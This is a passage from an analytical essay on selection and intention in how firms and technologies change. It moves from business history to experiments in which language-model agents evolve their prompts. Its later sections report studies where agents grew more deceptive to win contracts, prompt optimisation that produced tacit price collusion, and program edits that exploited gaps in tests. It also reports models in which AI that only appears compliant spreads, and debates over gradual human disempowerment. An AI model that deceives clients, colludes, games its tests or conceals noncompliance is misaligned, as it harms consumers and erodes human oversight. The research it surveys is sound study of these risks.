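The causes are in dispute. Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis (2024), in *Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level*, attribute the American change mostly to the rising cost of adjusting a workforce. Biondi and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely for Germany. They find that German firms have increasingly responded to higher productivity by raising their mark-ups, and that more productive firms tend to use methods that need less labour.

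The German result matters for the question of intention because selection on productivity is strong only if owners choose to expand and can do so. A bakery that learns to bake more cheaply can cut its prices and take customers from its rivals, or keep its prices and enjoy the profit. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) found that fixed assets grew fastest at firms of middling productivity, not at the most productive ones. Nelson and Winter's simulated firms invested all the profit they did not pay out, which gave selection more force than it seems to have in these countries.

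### Structural inertia and survival

In 1977 and again in 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that change among organisations comes mostly from new ones replacing old ones. Customers, lenders and employees prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. Both qualities depend on stable routines, so selection favours organisations that are hard to change. Hannan and Freeman called this resistance to change "structural inertia" and expected it to be strongest in an organisation's core, meaning its mission, lines of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy. An old organisation that rebuilds its core loses the advantages of experience and becomes nearly as likely to fail as a new one.

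Levinthal and Posen distinguish two dangers in changing an organisation. The new arrangement may be worse than the old one, because managers can't fully judge it before they try it. The change itself may also disrupt the organisation, especially when many other things depend on the part that changes. For example, a bakery that stops serving the public and supplies supermarkets instead needs different recipes, hours, packaging and vans. Evaluating a change off-line, before making it, can reduce the first danger but does little about the second.

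Studies of organisational mortality support part of this argument. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett (1993) followed 1,011 Finnish newspapers across 193 years. A major change, such as a change of content, immediately raised a newspaper's risk of failure, which then fell over time. Change was more dangerous for older newspapers. Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker (1986) studied voluntary social service organisations in Toronto and found that core changes tended to be disruptive, while peripheral changes tended to help.

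But organisations do not change at random. A newspaper may change its content because its readers are leaving, and it might have failed even sooner if it had done nothing. The risk of failure would then peak around the time of the change and fall among the papers that survived the crisis, as it does in the Finnish data. To measure the risk from change itself, a researcher needs to compare these papers with others that were in equal trouble but did not change.

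Heather Haveman (1992) studied savings and loan associations in California during a period when new technology and deregulation put the whole industry under pressure. Associations that moved into new markets often improved their finances and their chances of survival, particularly when the new business drew on skills they already had. Core change therefore isn't always fatal, and it can be less risky than staying the same when the environment has changed for the whole industry.

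The productivity figures do not settle this argument either. Improvement inside factories provided half or more of the productivity growth in American manufacturing over the decade, but it could have come from better machines and many small adjustments, without changing a firm's core features. Hannan and Freeman could be right about changes in a firm's basic form even in an industry where most productivity growth takes place inside existing plants.

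### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel changed its core business in the 1980s and prospered, and the case is well documented. It was an early leader in memory chips and in 1974 had more than four-fifths of the market for DRAM, the main type. Ten years later it had only a few per cent, because Japanese manufacturers could make the chips more cheaply and reliably. In *Fading Memories* (1994), Robert Burgelman, a professor of management, reconstructed what happened inside the company.

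Intel made its various products from the same kind of silicon discs, called wafers, and had limited capacity to process them. It assigned this capacity by the profit margin each wafer would earn. If, for example, a wafer of memory chips earned $500 above its costs and a wafer of microprocessors earned $2,000, the planners would give the next free place in the factory to microprocessors. As competition pushed down the price of memory, this rule moved Intel's production towards microprocessors month after month.

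Senior managers still thought of Intel as a memory company and continued to spend heavily on memory research. Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, later recalled that in 1985 he asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered that the new chief executive would get Intel out of the memory business, and the two decided to do it themselves. By then, only one of Intel's eight factories was still making memory chips.

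People at every level of Intel acted on purpose. The engineers wanted to design microprocessors that would sell, the planners wanted to fill the factories profitably, and the executives who kept the rule wanted to make good use of scarce capacity. But on Burgelman's account, most of the shift took place before any senior manager had chosen microprocessors as the company's main business. The new strategy was an unplanned result of many allocations, each aimed at profit.

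The rule selected among products inside the firm. Because it relied on margins, which reflected market prices, Intel could respond to competition in memory chips before that competition threatened the whole company. An economist who looked only at Intel's accounts would record the entire episode as change within one continuing firm. *Selection* treats the exit from memory chips partly as a case of a firm revising its criteria. But the executives changed their idea of what kind of company they ran in 1985, while the rule responsible for most of the exit stayed the same.

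The decision to close Intel's remaining memory business still freed people and money for microprocessors. The rule for factory capacity could not do this by itself because it did not govern research. The rule was also not wise in general, because a firm that always gives capacity to the product with the best current margin will deny capacity to a promising product whose margin is still low. Intel was also lucky that IBM had chosen an Intel microprocessor for a personal computer that sold in enormous numbers.

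### Small edits and large leaps

Historians of a company usually have to rely on what people remember. Elena Miu, Ned Gulley, Kevin Laland and Luke Rendell (2018) found a more complete record in 19 online programming contests held over 14 years. Each contest set a difficult problem, and a computer scored every program submitted. For most of a contest, everyone could read and copy everyone else's code. The archive contains failed programs as well as successful ones, and researchers can use it to measure how much each resembled earlier programs.

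Miu and her co-authors called a program that closely resembled the current leader a "tweak" and one that differed greatly from it a "leap". Among the programs that took the lead, tweaks outnumbered leaps 16 to 1. The results of leaps varied much more. Many were poor, but a few brought large improvements. Over time the programs became more alike as contestants focused on refining the best solution.

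Successful tweaks could have outnumbered successful leaps by 16 to 1 even if both were equally likely to succeed. If contestants had tried 1,600 tweaks and 100 leaps, and one in ten of each had taken the lead, there would have been 160 successful tweaks and 10 successful leaps. The contest also rewarded small steps, because anyone could take the lead by copying the best program and making it slightly faster.

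The programmers in these contests were working towards a goal whether they altered one line or replaced the whole method. A record of mostly small improvements is therefore no evidence that the people who made them were working blindly. Copying also mattered. Each program borrowed from only a few others, but repeated borrowing combined the ideas of many people.

### Violins, axes and rudders

This is a problem for the study of violin sound holes that Mesoudi used as an example of selection. Hadi Nia and colleagues (2015) worked out the physics of the holes and measured 470 instruments from the classic workshops of Cremona. Most of the air moves near a hole's edge, so a long, thin hole gives more power than a round one of the same area. The change from circles to the *f* shape roughly doubled how efficiently the air inside the instrument radiates sound. In the workshops of Amati, Stradivari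 and Guarneri, the holes then grew about 30 per cent longer over two centuries, raising the power by about 60 per cent.

They argue that these changes were accidental by comparing their speed with the errors a craftsman would make in copying an instrument by hand. If eight generations of makers had contributed equally to the 30 per cent increase, each would have lengthened the hole by about 3 per cent, or two to three millimetres, which is within the range of such errors.

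The calculation shows that copying errors were large enough to explain the lengthening of the violin's sound holes, but small deliberate changes would explain it equally well. Blind errors should have produced shorter holes as often as longer ones. This is hard to check with surviving violins, because players were more likely to look after the instruments that sounded good. A set of ordinary instruments from one workshop, including those that nobody prized, would be a better test. If the new holes were longer on average than the ones they copied, before any buyer had chosen among them, the makers' changes tended toward longer holes.

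Other tools also changed slowly. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe the axe that European traders brought to North America in the seventeenth century. Its head was small and round at the back, which made it hard to swing accurately and useless as a hammer. American blacksmiths gave it a heavier, flatter back, but this simple improvement took at least a century to develop and spread.

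Medieval sailors in the Mediterranean steered with oars mounted on the sides of the ship. One such oar was 18 metres long and weighed 11 tonnes. Shipbuilders in the Baltic instead hung a rudder from the stern on iron hinges. Boyd and colleagues think it likely that the builders combined a Norse steering oar with the hinges of castle and cathedral doors. They seem to have done this deliberately, since it is hard to see how a copying error could have produced the combination, but they did not foresee a complete modern ship. The new rudder sat in disturbed water and steered poorly, and later builders spent several centuries changing the masts, the sternpost and the shape of the hull to suit it.

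### What bow makers know

Researchers can ask living makers what they understand about their technology, which they can't do with medieval shipbuilders. The Hadza of Tanzania hunt with powerful bows that they make themselves. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) asked Hadza men how features of a bow affect the way it shoots, and compared their answers with the mechanics of bows. The men understood some of the relationships and trade-offs but not others.

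This fits the wheel experiment in Lille, where students improved a device they only partly understood, and it has the advantage of involving a tool that people depend on for food. Partial knowledge should produce partly directed variation. A man who knows how one feature of a bow affects the force of an arrow can change that feature when he needs to, and may leave others as he learned them. Those others could have improved because hunters copied the bows of successful men.

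But present knowledge is uncertain evidence of how the bow first developed. A maker who inherits a good design needs to understand less than someone trying to improve a bad one. Earlier makers may have known things that their successors forgot once the design stopped changing, or they may have known less, since people can learn how a bow works by using good ones. The interviews are better evidence of the changes that Hadza men could make on purpose today.

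### Why intention is hard to recover

The spread of a practice does not show that it was useful, let alone that someone intended it. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich give a genetic example from the Pacific island of Pingelap, where a gene that severely impairs vision became common because a chief's family happened to carry it. The family's position helped them survive the aftermath of a typhoon in the eighteenth century. Biologists therefore study what a feature does before they attribute it to selection, and historians of technology need to do the same.

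The spread of a useful design does not show whether it arose from intentional or blind variation. Rejected variants are more informative. If people were aiming well, even their failures should tend in the useful direction, and that tendency should change when their needs change. However, museums and company accounts preserve few failures, and a register of firms may list a merger as a closure even though no firm failed.

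Statements of purpose are most useful when they date from before the result. Burgelman's interviews can show what Intel's managers remembered, but people who know the outcome tend to see a plan behind it. The capacity figures are more reliable because the planners drew them up month by month. A business plan, budget request or laboratory notebook can also show what someone expected at the time. A historian who compared such forecasts with the results, for both abandoned and successful projects, could estimate how often planned changes worked. The records of the programming contests include nearly everything except forecasts, because the organizers did not ask contestants to predict their scores before submitting their code.

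## Experiments with AI agents and their users

In experiments with AI agents, researchers can keep the records that historians of technology lack. They can save every version of an agent's instructions, including the failures, and decide what information goes into each revision. Each agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) and follows a standing set of written instructions called a system prompt. A new agent can start with a copy of another's prompt, much as a second shop starts with the first shop's recipe.

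### Markets without foresight

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built markets in which nothing that shaped the prompts could take the market's rules into account. Each market had 20 agents. All of them ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The other payments depended on the market:

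- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and the length of the answer didn't matter.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token it produced. A token is a word or part of a word.

An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. The same language model wrote a prompt for its replacement by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The request for a rewrite did not mention the payments or ask for an improvement. The agents had no information about the payments, received no feedback and kept no memory.

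Most of the original agents were at risk of bankruptcy. They got 37 per cent of answers right, but an agent in the accuracy market needed to get 80 per cent right to break even. An average agent in that market could expect to lose 215 units a round, and three wrong answers at the start were enough to bankrupt it. In the token market, an agent with answers of average length lost about 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round.

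Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition that had no payments. The averages were:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The prompts also diverged. By the last rounds, prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check. One in the token market began "You are a silent calculator", and others forbade any reasoning. Each agent kept the same prompt for as long as it survived, so no agent had learned anything, and in this the agents resemble Alchian's random travellers.

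Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although nobody gained by being wrong. The model solves these problems more reliably when it writes out its working, so the agents that used the fewest tokens were also the least accurate. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was about as strong within each condition. Selection for short answers therefore reduced accuracy as a side effect.

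### Selection or a habit of rewriting

In each round of the neutral condition, two randomly chosen agents left, and their replacements had rewritten versions of randomly chosen prompts. Success therefore did not affect which prompts spread. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The uncorrected p-value was 0.039, but the rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the twelve tests they ran. Ten runs are too few to tell whether the rise was real. If it was, the reason may be that the rewriting model tends to add instructions to work carefully, whatever the agents are paid for.

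Accuracy rose 57 points in the accuracy market, 27 points more than in the neutral condition, and the difference is statistically significant. But this difference is only a rough measure of selection's effect. The neutral populations replaced two agents a round and the accuracy market only 0.74 on average, so any bias in the rewriting had more chances to build up in the neutral condition. In the token market, selection would have had to work against that bias, and accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral level. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the increase in answer length in the accuracy market, where answers were not significantly longer than in the neutral condition.

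The model's rewriting of prompts was blind to the market's rules, but it was not random. A model that favours careful working does so whether care is profitable or ruinous. The new prompts differed between the two markets only because the model was rewriting different parent prompts.

Selection also reduced the inherited differences among agents. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single original agent. On average, about five of the 20 original lineages survived in the accuracy market and almost seven in the neutral condition. The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and a pilot study helped to set the population size and the wording of the rewriting request. The experiment shows that these conditions are enough to produce adaptation. It does not show how common they are outside the laboratory, which matters for the dispute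 over whether AI systems could evolve in harmful ways.

### Agents that have the goal in writing

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which the prompts stated both the goal and the rule for survival. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent could give resources to another, which received twice the amount. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote strategies of their own. Over ten generations, cooperation rose in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in all five with GPT-4o.

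Both models are now old, but the experiment shows why a neutral condition is useful. In the most successful Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the GPT-4o run they were often less generous. The new agents may have been reasoning about the goal, or the models may have tended to revise strategies in those directions anyway, a bias that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they can't rule out. The stated goal also didn't determine which way to revise, since giving helps the group but leaves the giver with less.

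In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their own instructions. Two agents with private strengths and weaknesses competed for a contract. A third model played the client, and a fourth, which could see the private information, counted false claims. After a session, an agent worked out why it had won or lost and rewrote its instructions once. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent. For Qwen, a Chinese model, the win rate rose from 8 to 44 per cent and the share of turns with deception from 52 to 68 per cent.

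These agents were already deceptive before the rewrite, when at least 84 per cent of sessions contained a false claim. Ying and colleagues also tested agents steered towards honesty, and some of these won very often. But by the paper's count, the honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi agents made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without guidance, although they made them in fewer turns. This condition therefore provides little evidence on whether an honest bidder can win.

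The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a few users of another strategy could not displace. The experiment can't show this, because no agent went out of business or copied a rival. All the change took place inside individual agents, and it widened the differences between them. When the instructions allowed deception, the gap between the best and worst of the six models grew from 12 percentage points to 32, partly because all six had started close to zero.

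*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that two versions of a prompt led competing sellers to set markedly different prices. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had another language model read the sales records of two competing agents and revise the advice that both received. The model's task was to raise profits without including particular prices or secret signals in the advice. Over three rounds, the advice came to include keeping a steady discount relative to the other seller, avoiding equal prices and retreating quickly after a fall in sales.

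Total profit barely changed. The agents had already been charging more than they would under competition. But their prices became steadier, their profits became more even, and each agent's profit moved closer to what it would earn if a monopolist set both prices. The advice also worked in four markets not used in the optimisation. The revisions were clearly directed, since they responded to results. They also made the two competitors more alike, which would have left selection with less variation to act on if survival had depended on profit.

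Informed rewriting took one to three rounds to change behaviour, while the uninformed agents went through 25 rounds of bankruptcies. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison of speed. A better test would run the arithmetic markets again and give the rewriting model the payment rule in half of them. Informed rewriting should then produce short prompts in the token market even when parents are chosen at random.

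### Language models that edit programs

Program search comes closer to such a test. In genetic programming, a computer makes random changes to programs, scores the results and keeps the better ones. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues replaced the random changes with edits by a language model they had trained on changes that human programmers had made to real code.

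To compare the two methods, they put up to five bugs into a short program that adds four digits, each 0 or 1, and reports whether the sum is odd or even. Each method had to repair the program in a single step. The chance that a random change would succeed fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 random changes repaired all five, while the language model sometimes did. As with the bakery that had to change its dough, oven and rising time together, no single correction was enough, so an editor that could coordinate several changes had a large advantage. The model's training had also prepared it for this kind of problem, because the bugs were mostly misnamed variables, which programmers often correct.

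Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) applied the approach to open problems in mathematics and engineering. The system picks a promising program from its archive, gives it to a language model along with some others, prompts the model to change the program, and runs the result through an automatic test. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described applications including power grids and computing infrastructure. Beyer (2026) announced in July that any Google Cloud customer could use the system by supplying a starting algorithm and a goal.

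People still do much of the goal-setting. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent months revising the goals they gave it, as early results exposed constraints they had forgotten to state. Like Levinthal's Mendelian executive, these experts set the criteria for success.

### Informed edits against random ones

The easiest way to measure the value of directed variation is to change the source of the edits and keep the rest of the search the same. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) did this with a system that searches for formulas to fit data. The usual version asks a language model to refine a formula while preserving its useful terms. The comparison version replaced a random part of the formula with a randomly generated one. Over five runs on each of two datasets about oscillating systems, the language model's edits led to more accurate formulas,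 including for data outside the range used in the search. The advantage might be smaller for less familiar systems, because language models are trained on a great deal of physics.

Without selection, however, informed edits can produce less variety than random ones. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) started with a small program for moving around a grid, changed it 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. Random changes produced about 270 different programs with 143 different structures. A typical series of edits by a language model produced only about ten structures, because most edits swapped details, such as "left" for "right", inside a structure that had already appeared. Some series ended up alternating between the same two programs.

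The amount of variety depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Gurkan and colleagues asked for "exploratory modifications", the model produced about as much variety as random change. When they asked for "a small mutation", it produced fewer than two structures on average. Models also differed. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 structures, while Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes produced just one. Gurkan and colleagues did not test whether any of the programs worked, so the extra variety from random changes may have been mostly useless, although selection can only choose among designs that appear.

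The same problem arises in practical searches. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) looked for better rules for what a language model can drop from its working memory. It concluded that the editing model improves designs close to the starting program but does not find very different ones by itself. Some edits also raised the score by exploiting gaps in the test, so they were directed towards the measure of success and not towards what the researchers wanted. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), versions of the search that drew on several existing programs beat AlphaEvolve's result on packing circles into a square, while versions that did not fell short of it.

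Selection also supplies some of the information that makes the edits good. Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026), in *DeltaEvolve*, took the AlphaEvolve method and changed what the language model saw before each edit. In the standard version, it saw some of the best programs so far with their scores. One variant hid the scores, and another kept the scores but showed programs picked at random from the archive. Higher results are better:

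| Task | Best programs with scores | Best programs without scores | Random programs with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising an unknown function | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 |
| Packing hexagons | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 |
| Finding formulas | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 |
| Solving differential equations | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 |
| Speeding up a calculation | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 |

Hiding the scores from the model changed the results by less than 3 per cent, while showing it random programs instead of surviving ones lowered them by between 9 and 46 per cent. The model could evidently work out what to try next from the surviving programs, as Campbell would have expected, and the scores added little. Directed variation did not replace selection in this system, because the model's edits got worse when the examples it saw had not been selected.

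More specific information helps. A single score can't show which change made the difference, just as a bakery's monthly takings can't show whether sales changed because of the new flour or the new oven. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) gave the editing model information about how changes to each part of a program had affected different measures. This method performed best on nine of twelve datasets, and on ten of the twelve it typically matched an earlier system's final score within 31 of its 100 attempts. Knowledge from outside the search can also help. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), a circle-packing search that started with a score of 0.389 reached 2.735 when the model relied on its existing knowledge, and 2.981 when it could also use published research.

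### Business advice and shared ideas

People who use AI decide which of its suggestions to follow. Nicholas Otis and colleagues studied this in a trial, reported before 2025, with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen group access to an AI adviser over WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no clear difference to business performance. But compared with similar owners without the adviser, owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15 per cent better, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse.

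Advice of this kind widens the differences between firms that selection acts on. Suppose one shop takes £80 a day and another £120. With effects of the size found in Kenya, they would take about £74 and £138, and the gap would grow from £40 to £64. Under the growth rule in the earlier two-firm example, selection between them would become about 2.6 times as strong. The trial did not test this effect on selection, since most of the owners were not competing with one another. The separate estimates for strong and weak businesses are also less certain than the overall average effect, because each comes from only part of the sample.

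Other studies have found that AI narrows differences. In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, some writers of very short stories could ask a language model for ideas. Readers rated their stories as better, and the less creative writers gained most, but the stories were also more alike. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch found the same loss of variety in 2025 when they re-examined experiments on brainstorming. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine of those who used ChatGPT named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle" independently of one another.

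These results are compatible with the Kenyan trial, because firms with similar ideas can still perform differently. If every bakery in a town received the same ten suggestions, the bakers would together try fewer kinds of loaf. But a good baker might pick the two suggestions that suited the shop, while a struggling one picked two that wasted money. The bakeries' profits would then differ more, even as their ideas became more alike. Selection among the bakeries would grow stronger, but it would favour bakers who judge advice well, and there would be fewer new loaves to copy.

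### AI as a substitute or a complement

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models what this loss of variety could do over many generations. In the paper's terms, people use AI as a complement when they ask it for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, and as a substitute when they let it produce most of the work. The model extends one that Joseph Henrich published in 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but a few do better than the person they copied, and the next generation learns from them.

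Two numbers describe the learning. The typical shortfall is α, and the spread of results around it is β. Zhong and colleagues assume that using AI as a complement cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while using it as a substitute cuts both by half. If *N* people learn from someone with skill *z*, the average learner reaches *z* − α + 0.58β and the best learner can expect to reach *z* − α + β(ln *N* + 0.58). For 100 people, with invented starting values of 4 for α and 1 for β, this gives:

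| Use of AI | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Best learner, compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| Complement | −2.7 | +1.7 |
| Substitute | −1.7 | +0.6 |

In a mixed population, everyone copies the same person, so people who use AI as a substitute do better on average and others adopt their habit. But once everyone does this, the best skill rises by only 0.6 per generation, compared with 1.7 if everyone used AI as a complement. In Zhong and colleagues' main simulation, the two uses of AI started in separate populations, each with 10 per cent early adopters. The substitute population was ahead at first, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations.

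When all three kinds of user competed in one population, only the substitute users survived. Selection among individuals thus favoured the habit that left less variation for later selection. Complement users could win if people learned mostly within their own group, because their groups then outperformed the others.

These results depend on the size of the cuts in α and β. Zhong and colleagues base the direction of both effects on experiments, but the 50 per cent cut in spread is an assumption. With a cut of about 28 per cent and the other values in the table unchanged, substitute users would progress as fast as complement users. The Kenyan trial also suggests that better advice doesn't always bring people's results closer together.

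The model also leaves out discoveries made by AI, since AI in the model only changes how well people copy one another. Han, Leibo and colleagues point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, found strong moves that were alien to human play. AlphaEvolve and its successors also improve on the programs people give them. Where AI supplies the improvements, progress depends less on how much people's work varies and more on whether the AI keeps producing new kinds of design.

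## Whether people who steer AI escape selection

An AI system's principal is the person or organisation that decides which system a firm uses, what to ask of it and when to replace it. If all twenty bakeries in the town use AI systems to set prices and answer customers, the bakers choose among a population of AI systems, and the customers choose among a population of bakers. A baker can therefore have complete control over her AI system and still go out of business.

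Suppose every AI system does exactly what its baker asks. One baker tells hers never to describe yesterday's bread as fresh, while a rival sets no such rule. Customers can't tell the difference until they get home, so the rival sells more, opens a second shop and installs the same system and instructions there. Misleading claims become more common, although no AI has disobeyed and no baker has changed her policy.

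### How far people control the selection of AI

Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI systems and will tend to favour selfish ones. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, intended or not. He thinks AI meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which match the variation, inheritance and selection described earlier, because many different systems exist, developers build new versions from old ones, and some versions spread more than others. He expects competition to push companies and armies to hand more decisions to the most effective systems, which he expects to deceive people, seek power and observe few moral limits.

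In one of his illustrations, some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, and less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. Agents with the looser rule have more options, so they should do better whenever breaking the law is advantageous. But the agents differ because their companies gave them different instructions, and both kinds may be perfectly obedient. The example therefore shows selection among companies at least as much as among AI systems.

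In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders don't let aggressive animals reproduce. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian spaces to argue that intelligent direction makes a process less typically Darwinian. They think choosing among the variants matters more than designing them, because a breeder who has only random mutations to work with can still decide which animals have offspring.

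Boudry and Friederich say that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, because an army could select them for lethality, as people have bred dogs for fighting. They also consider an AI system that hides its selfish motives from the people selecting it, but reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the scenario can't explain where selfishness comes from. However, selection can favour concealment even if no system has a motive to conceal anything. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by the economists Lo and Zhao (2026), models people who penalise bad behaviour but sometimes misjudge it. In the model, if the penalties are very strong, systems that merely appear compliant can spread faster than systems that comply.

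In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Szathmáry and Steels, distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, in which selection arises from an open environment. They doubt that breeders will stay in control. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers selected animals and plants for traits that did not affect the farmers' control over them, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which gives people control over other species.

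In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents that send messages and spend money, because a chess program can act only on a chessboard. Müller and his co-authors also object that AI has many selectors, including users, hobbyists and competitors. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, as when thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central programme. He also thinks that people with different aims are less likely to converge on a single kind of AI.

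The exchange continued in the same journal in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, stress that people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing animals and plants by their visible traits without knowing any genetics. But the results weren't always harmless, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

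Both sides agree that AI systems able to copy themselves without human supervision would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close such systems are. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They suggest checking whether an AI system's instructions, memories or tools persist and vary, and what determines which versions spread. They also want developers to record each version's ancestry, which would supply the links between parents and offspring that the Price equation needs.

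Boudry's point about many breeders leaves open who gets to remain a breeder. Dog breeders can pursue different aims because buyers want different dogs. If every breeder depended on one market that paid only for speed, those who bred for gentleness would sell fewer dogs and eventually give up. The remaining breeders would all want fast dogs, though every dog would still be domesticated.

### Obedient AI and competing owners

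Boudry and Friederich consider whether competition could produce dangerous AI that no company wants, and compare AI with aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete for passengers, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety, but nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not erode safety if customers, regulators and courts punish unsafe firms.

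The condition is demanding. Airline passengers bear the risk themselves and hear about crashes, so they have both a reason to avoid a dangerous airline and the information to do it. Someone who buys an AI system to write advertisements may not care if it misleads other people. Boudry and Friederich also report that some analysts think excessive safety rules have held back nuclear power. If those analysts are right, reactors became safer while selection worked against the companies that built them, which lost business to other energy producers.

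Boudry and Friederich name two ways in which AI differs from these technologies. It has so many uses that regulators can't easily list in advance what might go wrong, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. They see no reason why either difference would favour selfish AI. They may be right, but a ruthless owner can use an obedient system to do harm even if the system isn't selfish.

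*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even without a hostile AI or a sudden technical breakthrough. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over more of this work, organisations that rely on people may lose out to those that don't, and institutions then have less reason to respond to human wishes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this mechanism as competitive selection among many systems, in which nobody has to intend the outcome.

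A bakery owner who lets an AI system change prices and staffing overnight might outcompete one who checks every decision. After some years, the successful owners might be in charge only in name, still signing the accounts but no longer knowing the business well enough to overrule the system.

Lo and Zhao model a similar loss of independence. In each generation, people either keep the ability to manage without AI or rely on it completely. Independence reduces their growth by 30 per cent in normal times, but when AI fails, only independent people have offspring. Selection favours a share of independent people equal to the chance of AI failure divided by this reduction in growth. That share is 40 per cent if AI fails in 12 per cent of generations, but 10 per cent if it fails in 3 per cent. In one of the paper's examples, more than 40 per cent must be independent before people can impose penalties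 strong enough to make compliance the better strategy for AI. More reliable AI would therefore leave fewer people able to control it.

The model treats independence as an inherited tendency, so people in it can't notice the danger and decide to keep their skills. Real organisations sometimes do this, as when a hospital maintains a generator it rarely needs. Lo and Zhao therefore suggest institutions that preserve more independence than selection would.

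*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption needs a defence, because people who lose their jobs also buy less, and those who can still vote may demand taxes or bans. *The Veto Variable* argues that a single AI agent could leave people with only nominal authority, even if there were no competition and the agent were required to protect human welfare. If so, reducing competition would not remove the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

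The strength of selection is also uncertain. Dosi and his co-authors found that differences in productivity explained less than a fifth of the differences in firms' growth in the four countries they studied. If that remains true, a firm that hands its decisions to AI could be more efficient than its rivals for years without displacing them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this displacement could happen, but only measurements could show how fast.

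### Firms that can copy their staff

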